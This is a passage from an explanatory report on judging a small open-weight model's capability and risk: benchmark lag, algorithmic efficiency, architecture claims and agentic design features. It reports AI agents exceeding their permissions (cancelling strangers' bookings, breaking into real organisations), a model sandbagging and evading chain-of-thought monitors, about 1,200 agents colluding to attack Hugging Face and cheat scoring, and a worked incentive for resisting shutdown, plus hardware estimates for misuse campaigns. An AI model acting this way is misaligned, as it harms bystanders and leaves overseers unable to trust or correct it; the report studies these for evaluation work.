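| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from LG AI Research, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent the previous December.

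The shorter lags are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its overall range of 6 to 12 months.

Evidence from open-weight models of all sizes supports this warning. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen, but some of the difference may have other causes, such as faulty hosting of the open models during private tests. If the same ratio held for models that run on gaming cards, a seven-month lag on GPQA-Diamond would correspond to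 a little over a year on private questions.

Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Eight months later, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, with 42 points on the index, and that Gemma 4 31B had matched it at its low setting, with 39. Neither is GPT-5's strongest setting, so the two smaller models probably lagged the best model of August 2025 by more than eight months.

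The small models were also good at different things. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a set of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. On a test of factual knowledge that also measures how well a model avoids making things up, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis notes that recall of facts tends to improve with the number of parameters. A small model may therefore be a worse source of obscure technical knowledge but still operate software well. If it can search the web, it can make up for some of the missing knowledge.

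Private tests by individual users suggest that the progress is not all due to developers tuning their models for benchmarks. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) reports that three laptop-sized models all scored zero on a coding test he had written. Four months later, two new ones each scored 90 percent, within the 80 to 100 percent range of the commercial models he tried. This was one small test, but the developers are unlikely to have trained for it.

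By August 2026, the amount of memory a model needed had become an even worse guide to its score. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters.

All these comparisons use the best small models, and there is no reason to assume that an unfamiliar model is one of them. According to Epoch AI's data, in March 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 66 percent on GPQA-Diamond, LG's 7.8-billion-parameter model scored 63 percent, and a 24-billion-parameter model from Nous Research scored 38 percent. All three could run on the same card. The example model could match frontier models from about a year earlier on many tasks if it is as good as the best of its size, but an evaluator cannot tell from the card whether it is that good.

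### A small machine is not a fixed limit on danger

A small model's lag behind the frontier can also be falsely reassuring, because the frontier keeps advancing. If helping someone break into a computer network takes a certain level of skill, a model with that skill is dangerous even if newer models are better. Evaluators should ask whether the small model has reached that level. Models that run on the same hardware also keep improving.

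*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47 over that period. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which is hard to justify because a score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. The improvement was still very large, and little of it came from better hardware.

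Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a similar trend in more than 5,000 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model size needed to reach an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. However, newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, so the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, and the best results still need expensive hardware.

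### Access, copies and recall

Low hardware requirements suggest that a model is less capable, but they also make it harder to control. If the company behind the example model releases the parameters, anyone with a suitable gaming card can run it without renting a server or opening an account. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the public will probably be able to use any new frontier capability without restrictions within a year, which makes regulation harder.

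Copies are also easy to make. At 4 bits, the example model is a file of about 17 GB, which takes 23 minutes to download on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A trillion-parameter model would take about 11 hours. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the small file is also easier to steal unnoticed. Each copy can run on a separate machine, and a thousand gaming cards would cost about $2.5 million, which is less than many companies spend on software.

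No developer can recall an open-weight model of any size, but size somewhat affects how much control anyone has over its use. Few people can afford the machines for Muse Spark Open, and Digital Trends suggests that others try it through hosting services. A host has much the same controls as a company that sells access to its own model. Someone who runs a small model at home doesn't depend on a host and can ignore safety updates. Puri points out that OpenAI has closed accounts used for cyberattacks, which gives attackers a reason to prefer models that run offline.

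Puri also estimated the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, using historical cases to set the scale of the campaigns. Ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips first sold in 2017, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign and cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. One case involved 50,000 to 100,000 automated social media posts about Brexit. At 100 tokens per second on one gaming card, the example model could write 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each in about 14 hours.

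Puri acknowledges that the estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which nobody has fully shown. Writing 100,000 posts is also easier than getting anyone to believe them. Still, the estimates suggest that a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop attackers. Restricting hardware wouldn't help much, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop ordinary uses such as predicting protein structures, which Puri found need more hardware.

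### Running a small model for longer

The size of a machine also doesn't show how long someone runs it. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers often improves the result. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemma 4 31B scored 32 on the Intelligence Index without reasoning and 39 with it, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) found that a smaller Gemma 4 model wrote ten out of ten short programs correctly without reasoning and only five with it.

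A user can also make many attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give an 87 percent chance. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, the example model could make all hundred on one card in less than an hour and a half. Running several attempts at once could be faster, because the card can use each parameter it reads for more than one attempt, but each attempt needs its own memory.

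Repeated attempts help most when a program can recognise success, as when an attacker tries to break into a test copy of software. They help much less when a person has to check every answer, and not at all if the model always makes the same mistake. An evaluator who gives the example model one try at each task could still badly underestimate what an attacker could get from it with many tries.

The evaluator should test the 16-bit version as well as the compressed one, because an attacker could rent a single 80 GB data-centre chip and fit the 64 GB version on it. Disconnecting the gaming computer from the internet for part of the test would also help, because a scaffold can send difficult questions to a much larger model elsewhere, so that the card runs only part of the system.

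## Algorithmic sophistication: efficiency gains and claims of a new architecture

The company behind the example model claims that it has a new architecture, which could make the model more capable than an evaluator would expect from its training compute and size. The evaluator needs to know what kind of sophistication the company is claiming and how good its evidence is.

### Novel, complicated or efficient

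"Sophisticated" can mean novel, complicated or efficient. Only efficiency bears directly on what a system can do, because a more efficient algorithm produces more capability per FLOP. A novel design can be worse than the one it replaces, and a complicated design can have parts that contribute nothing.

One large recent improvement required no new component, only a change in model size and the amount of training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to add parameters rather than training tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching to the new advice was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, assuming that developers had followed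 the old advice.

A new architecture can still matter to an evaluator, because tools for inspecting transformers may not work on it. Some design features, such as long-term memory, can also make a system more dangerous without making it more efficient. But neither point is a reason to assume that a new architecture makes a model more capable.

### Effective compute

Researchers express efficiency in the same unit as training compute:

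effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if a better algorithm reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, it in effect triples the developer's compute. If the example model's architecture gave a threefold gain over a standard transformer, the model's effective compute would be about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A gain of about 3.5 times would make it equivalent to a standard transformer trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

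An efficiency gain can be interpreted only relative to a reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing budgets. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one. A company that advertises "ten times the efficiency" should therefore have to name the algorithm it is using for comparison.

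### How fast efficiency improves

A standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and started from Hoffmann's scaling law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

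effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, a little under 3× a year. The 95 percent interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared.

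Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithm and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them separates k from b. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

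This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, they got 3.5× a year, with a much narrower interval of 2.6× to 4.8×. This estimate isn't necessarily better, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a fit across all of them attributes some of the algorithms' gains to compute. The 3.5× is for models with the best algorithms for their time, for which the Llama method gave 9×.

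Published estimates of efficiency gains run as high as 60× a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain AI. The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. To estimate it, a researcher picks a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures the slope of the decline in compute over time. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median slope is about 16× a year and a weighted average is about 60×.

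Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the outputs of earlier models and already know that the goal is achievable. Some of the apparent gain may also come from training for the benchmarks. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a model like the example, which is probably well behind the leaders, but it is also the noisiest. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as a monthly trend would give a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

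Epoch AI also cautions that many estimates assume all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. This is clearly false, so the true rate could be several times slower or faster than estimated. No estimate fully captures progress in post-training. The article's author guesses that overall progress is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2× and 50×.

In the example model's case, a capability that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 2.9 × 10^24 after ln(3.5) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

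| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 14 months |
| Ho and colleagues, all models used for k | 3.5× | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama models used for k | 6× | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 6 to 7 months |
| Catch-up, median slope | 16× | 5 months |
| Catch-up, top of Barnett's range | 60× | under 4 months |

The estimates of yearly efficiency gain differ by a factor of 20, but the times they give for closing the gap differ by less than a year, because the example model is only a factor of 3.5 below 10^25 FLOP. If its maker used good current methods, the model could plausibly match one trained with 10^25 FLOP a year or so earlier. The table cannot show whether the company used such methods. That matters less than it may seem, because on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone*, 3.5 times as much compute adds about 0.21 to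 a model's capability, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Running a model also gets more efficient. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms improve this efficiency by about 3× a year. To separate that gain from the effects of stronger competition and cheaper chips, they studied the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

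### Where the gains come from

Epoch AI doubts that a yearly rate of efficiency gains means researchers keep inventing better architectures. It cites GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different.

Better training data is one explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest. This works out at 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for recipes. If only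 the recipes had improved, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP would have taken almost six years to come within the example model's budget.

The comparison probably understates the benefits of architecture. Patel and Han point out that many design changes were useful mainly because they let developers train larger models stably, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. Careful data selection may also help small models more than large ones. Still, a company that attributes a good model to its architecture could easily have got most of the improvement from its data.

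The other explanation is that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed or replaced individual parts of a small transformer, such as its activation functions and optimiser, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a gain of less than 10× at that scale.

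They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with Hoffmann's advice on parameters and tokens, accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

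The extrapolation is the weak part of the study. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version, noted that it covered about five powers of ten, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the slopes. If loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, falls with compute C as C^(−p) for the old architecture and as C^(−q) for the new one, then the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − p/q). The gain is therefore the same at every scale if the slopes are equal, and keeps growing if the new architecture has the steeper slope (q > p).

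Suppose the example company shows that its architecture gives a gain of 1.5× at 10^19 FLOP. If the slopes are equal, the gain is still 1.5× at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. With invented slopes of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, it grows to about 18×. A test at one size could not distinguish between these two cases. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility of an algorithm that does worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones.

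### How to test a claim of a new architecture

Researchers test a new architecture by training it and a standard transformer with the same data, number of parameters and amount of compute. They also need to tune both with equal care. For example, researchers long believed that SGD, one method of updating a transformer's parameters, was inherently worse than another method, Adam. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work found that the gap was very small with the right settings. A company that tunes its own design for months and the standard one for an afternoon can report a large advantage even if its design is no better.

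If the new design does better, the next step is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part at a time and training the model again. If performance barely changes, that part wasn't responsible for the improvement. Researchers should also test the parts together. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they got 21.7×, but the actual combined gain was 7.9×. A company that multiplied accurate individual results in this way could overstate the total gain by a factor of almost three.

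Researchers should repeat the comparison at several sizes to find out whether the gain grows with scale. This doesn't have to be expensive. A single A100 performs 10^20 FLOP in about nine days at 40 percent utilisation, so a small cluster could run dozens of experiments of that size in a month. The final comparison should use questions that the developers have never seen.

An evaluator who has only the finished model can't separate the effects of its architecture from those of its data. The evaluator can still test what the model does, which is better evidence of its present hazard than an efficiency estimate. The company's claim of a new architecture matters more for predicting its next model and what other developers could build if they copied the design.

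### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which had only 27 million parameters, about 1,200 times fewer than the example model. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. It attributed the model's performance to a structure inspired by the brain, with one module for slow planning and another for fast, detailed work. Posts about the model got more than four million views.

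ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, checked the claim and published its results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles of the same kind and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered 32 percent impressive for such a small model. A model merely fitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10 percent or less.

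In the ablations, the brain-inspired structure appeared to contribute little to HRM's score. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and changed nothing else, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, even without tuning. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

A much less publicised feature contributed more to HRM's performance. The model feeds its answer back into itself to refine it, a process ARC Prize calls the outer loop. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass.

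HRM's performance also depended on its training data, which included examples from the same 400 puzzles its makers tested it on, but not the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31 percent. Most of its ability therefore came from learning those particular puzzles. The model identifies each puzzle by a label it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

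Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model went further in the direction the ablation suggested. Its design is simpler than HRM's, with a single network that repeatedly refines its answer, and it has about 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as HRM. ARC Prize gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards and lists its scores as about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than HRM's.

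Even with this simpler design, a substantial part of the score came from the way the model was run, according to an analysis of the released model by Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. The software makes altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating the grid, collects an answer for each copy, and takes a majority vote.

These models are unusually efficient. ARC Prize describes such networks as extremely small for their ARC-AGI performance. But a 7-million-parameter grid solver can't write a phishing email or find a flaw in a program, and its score is almost no evidence of whether a larger version could. An evaluator who took 45 percent on a reasoning test as a sign of general intelligence would greatly overestimate the hazard.

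HRM also raises the question of how many times the example model uses each parameter per token. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens assumes that it uses each one once. If the new architecture passes every token through the same parameters eight times, the training compute could be up to eight times the estimate, or about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the announced number of parameters would be correct.

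### Byrnes's argument for danger on little hardware

The efficiency estimates above concern gradual improvements or variations on existing methods. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argued in a 2025 essay, "Brain in a box in a basement", that a different kind of algorithm could be far more capable than language models and need very little hardware. A small team could then build a system more intelligent than any person before governments or large companies realised what the team had. His conclusion depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

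Byrnes starts from the premise that there is an undiscovered, fairly simple method of learning and reasoning that is much more powerful than today's methods. His main evidence is the human brain. People learned to do physics and build rockets with brains that had not evolved for either, which suggests that the brain uses a general method of learning rather than a collection of special skills.

The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that it is simple or that anyone will find it soon. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop brains, and a newborn's brain already has much of its structure. A more common objection, that someone would have found such a method by now, is not very convincing because the same could have been said of the transformer in 2016. Past progress gives Byrnes some support. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains they measured,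 on a logarithmic scale, to the change from the LSTM to the transformer, which suggests that a single discovery can matter more than years of small improvements.

He also argues that the new method would need little compute to train or run. Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by several powers of ten, but 10^15 operations per second is a reasonable middle figure. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain would have performed about 10^24 operations by age 30. That is a third of the example model's training compute. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, 10^24 FLOP might be enough for human-level intelligence.

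On these numbers, "little hardware" still means more than one gaming card. A top card performs about 2 × 10^14 operations per second at its 16-bit peak. At 40 percent utilisation, one card would need about 400 years to reach 10^24 operations, although 400 cards could do it in a year for about $1 million. The team would first have to discover the algorithm, which could take many failed training runs. If the algorithm's advantage appeared only at large scale, as much of the transformer's apparently did, a small team might abandon it before discovering that advantage. But a method more efficient than the brain's would need less hardware than this calculation suggests.

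The next premise is that very little research separates an unimpressive early version from one that surpasses people. Language models gained useful abilities early because they learned from what people had written. Byrnes expects that a system that has to work things out for itself will look almost useless until its learning method is nearly right, and will then improve very quickly.

Nothing in the recent record resembles such a jump. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved fairly steadily on their capability scale, and that the pace roughly doubled from about April 2024. A forecast made that September, just before reasoning models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. These findings are evidence against sudden jumps within the current approach, but weaker evidence about an approach nobody has tried, so the premise remains speculative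 rather than refuted.

For the danger to come from a small team in a basement, that team would also have to reach dangerous capabilities first and keep its lead. Large companies employ more researchers, can run more experiments, and could use AI systems to search for new algorithms. If the idea became known, they could also run it on far more hardware. They might reach the same capabilities with language models before anyone discovered the alternative. A small team might still succeed if the crucial insight were obscure and the larger companies were committed to another approach.

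Great intelligence on little hardware would not by itself show that a system had harmful intentions. In a companion essay, Byrnes argues that a powerful system of this kind would by default pursue its goals without concern for people. An opponent could reply that developers might shape its goals during training or keep it away from the tools it would need to do harm. Those precautions would be less reassuring if the system improved too quickly for its developers to study it.

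Each premise is possible, but the conclusion requires all of them, and nobody can reliably assign probabilities to most of them. Barnett considers a dramatically more efficient approach a more speculative threat than continued ordinary progress. He also considers both almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn an algorithm once it is widely known. This seems a good reason for governments to watch for such a discovery, but not for an evaluator to assume that each company with a new architecture has made it.

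Ordinary progress could also make small machines much more capable. At 40 percent utilisation, one gaming card performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, nearly 4,000 times less than 10^25. If efficiency improved by 3× a year, then after about seven and a half years a single card could achieve in a year what takes 10^25 FLOP today. At 6× a year this would take less than five years, and at 60× about two. The actual times would probably be longer, because one card could not use the gains that depend on large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for runs of about 10^16 FLOP improved by only about 20× in a decade, less than the hardware did.

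The example model does not look like Byrnes's brain in a box. Its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while a person hears and reads fewer than a billion words by adulthood, so any new architecture has not made the model learn language nearly as efficiently as a person does. Until the company provides comparisons at several sizes, an evaluator should assume the model is an ordinary one with good training data and use 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP as the starting estimate. The evaluator should also ask how many times the model uses each parameter per token. A verified tenfold gain would raise the model's effective compute to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP and would be a reason to closely watch what the company trains next.

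## Design features that change the danger without raising test scores

Good tests will usually show when a more efficient algorithm has made a model more capable, but other design choices can make a system more dangerous without changing its scores. Suppose the company in the example builds two systems from its 32-billion-parameter model, and both get the same score on every benchmark. One answers each question and then forgets it. The other remembers its users, keeps learning from them, operates software and exchanges messages with a thousand copies of itself. Many benchmarks would miss the difference because they consist of separate questions that give a system no chance to use its memory or take actions.

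*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but lacks affordances because they cannot act on the world. Benchmarks mostly measure intelligence, so a system can become more agentic without scoring any higher. The paper claims that people could lose control of an AI system only if it has all three properties. Deliberate misuse requires less of the system, because the attacker can supply the goal.

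### Memory and learning after release

A plain language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Developers can give it memory by having the scaffold save notes and load them next time, or by building storage into the architecture. The system can then carry a plan from one session to the next and accumulate information about who operates it and when they check on it. An attacker could also plant an instruction that takes effect weeks later. Single-session tests would not detect any of this.

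Bengio and colleagues propose a system with no memory between queries, so that two identical queries get identical results. An evaluator can test any system for this by sending it the same query before and after a lot of other activity. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator has to switch off the randomness or compare many answers. A simpler check is to mention an invented fact in one session and ask about it in another. The evaluator should also look for shared files or services where the system can leave notes, since these can act as memory even if nobody designed them to.

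Learning after release changes a model's parameters, so earlier test results describe a different model from the one in use. How dangerous this is depends largely on what the model learns from. If a company rewards answers that keep people using its service, training favours whatever influences users most, which could include flattering a disturbed user's delusions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would forbid any training on the effects of a model's released answers. They would also forbid choosing the next version by how well earlier versions did in use, which a company might not regard as learning.

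An evaluator can detect changes by repeating the same tests at intervals. An evaluator with access to the parameter file can also compute a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any parameter does. The company's training records should show which user data it feeds back into the model.

### Freedom to act through tools

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian gym member who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a waitlist. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations through the booking system, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo this, but it couldn't. A chatbot with the same test scores but no access to the booking system could only have suggested this.

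An evaluator should list every tool, account and network connection a system has, then check what it can actually reach. Lu and Bengio also discuss three incidents that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed in 2026. Agents under test had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left their machines connected. They treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

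A test of hacking skill would not show the difference between those two models. To look for it, an evaluator can build a simulated workplace in which the quickest way to finish a task harms a bystander, and count how often the system chooses that way. The evaluator should also record how many actions the system can take before a person has to approve one. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should base rules for AI agents on these sequences of autonomous actions. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already lists autonomy and access to tools among its criteria.

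### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models usually write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this gives developers an unusual opportunity, because a second program can read the working and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models that cheated in tests have written "Let's hack" in their working.

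The argument rests partly on how a transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, with information moving only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry out a long chain of steps, the model has to write intermediate results as text and read them back, so on hard tasks the text is part of its working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and training could change that tendency. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks a model could write down innocent steps and keep incriminating ones inside the network, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning.

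They also warn that developers could easily lose this opportunity. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in clear English. If developers instead train the written reasoning to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave things out. New architectures could do long chains of reasoning in internal numbers without putting them into words. Two models could then solve the same problems equally well while only one left a readable record. Unreadable reasoning makes other hazards harder to find and weakens one of the safeguards against them, though it is not itself a way to do harm.

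Korbak and colleagues suggest several tests:

- Ask another language model to judge how clear the working is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for this, which also asks how much of the necessary reasoning the text covers.
- Measure how well the model solves hard problems when it can't write anything down.
- Alter the working and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may be mostly for show.
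- Give the model chances to misbehave and count how often a monitor catches it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. Such underperformance is especially serious for an evaluator because a low score may not reflect what the model can do.

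OpenAI points out that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade. But standard tests also showed a decline in monitorability, according to a passage that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes from Astra's system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument that hard tasks force a transformer to write things down.

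On OpenAI's other tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but the drop is harder to interpret if the monitors depend on reasoning that the model now reveals less often.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed safety experts, who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. A looped transformer sends each token through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The number of times the example model uses each parameter per token therefore affects both its training compute and how much of its reasoning people can expect to read.

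### Many copies that communicate

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long time. It partly credited agents that risked failing their own tasks by running experiments and then shared the results.

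A simple calculation shows how communication can have such a large effect. Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of completing each one. An agent working alone completes all four with probability 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If a hundred agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.1^4)^100 ≈ 0.01

Now let 25 agents attempt each step and pass any success to the next 25. The chance of finishing rises to about 74 percent:

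(1 − 0.9^25)^4 ≈ 0.74

The numbers are invented, and real agents may repeat one another's mistakes or waste time coordinating. METR cautions that it would need more experiments to know how hard the milestones were. It also could not tell how much of the coordination helped. The agents' main aim was to find a general way to cheat the test's scoring, and they did not achieve it during the period METR studied. Still, testing one agent at a time would probably have underestimated what the group could do.

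Communication can also affect what agents are inclined to do. Lu and Bengio quote one agent that recognised an attack as outside its task but continued, reasoning, "Peers doing it." An evaluator can measure both effects by running groups of different sizes with and without a shared channel, keeping total compute the same. When a developer claims its agents are isolated, the evaluator should check whether one session can leave anything that another can read.

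### Training towards distant goals

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for a single answer or for results that take months to appear. Rewarding longer-term results can give the model a reason to resist control. Suppose a system gets one unit of reward a day and its operators will switch it off tomorrow. If it tries to stop them, it loses three units and has a 50% chance of succeeding. A system that plans over T days would gain 0.5 × T units on average from trying, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it plans more than six days ahead. This example shows only why the length of the plan matters, since real models may not calculate this way and training on rewards doesn't necessarily produce a model that wants reward.

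Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that an advanced system trained to maximise reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they might withhold that reward, and that other long-term planning agents have a similar incentive. They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that can plan around its operators could recognise a test and cooperate until it had a better opportunity. They therefore propose banning developers from building such agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed for them.

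The proposal concerns agents that plan over long periods far better than people do, not every chatbot that can schedule tasks. The threshold for "sufficiently capable" is hard to set, especially if regulators can't trust the tests. But the argument is still a good reason for evaluators to inspect training records as well as behaviour.

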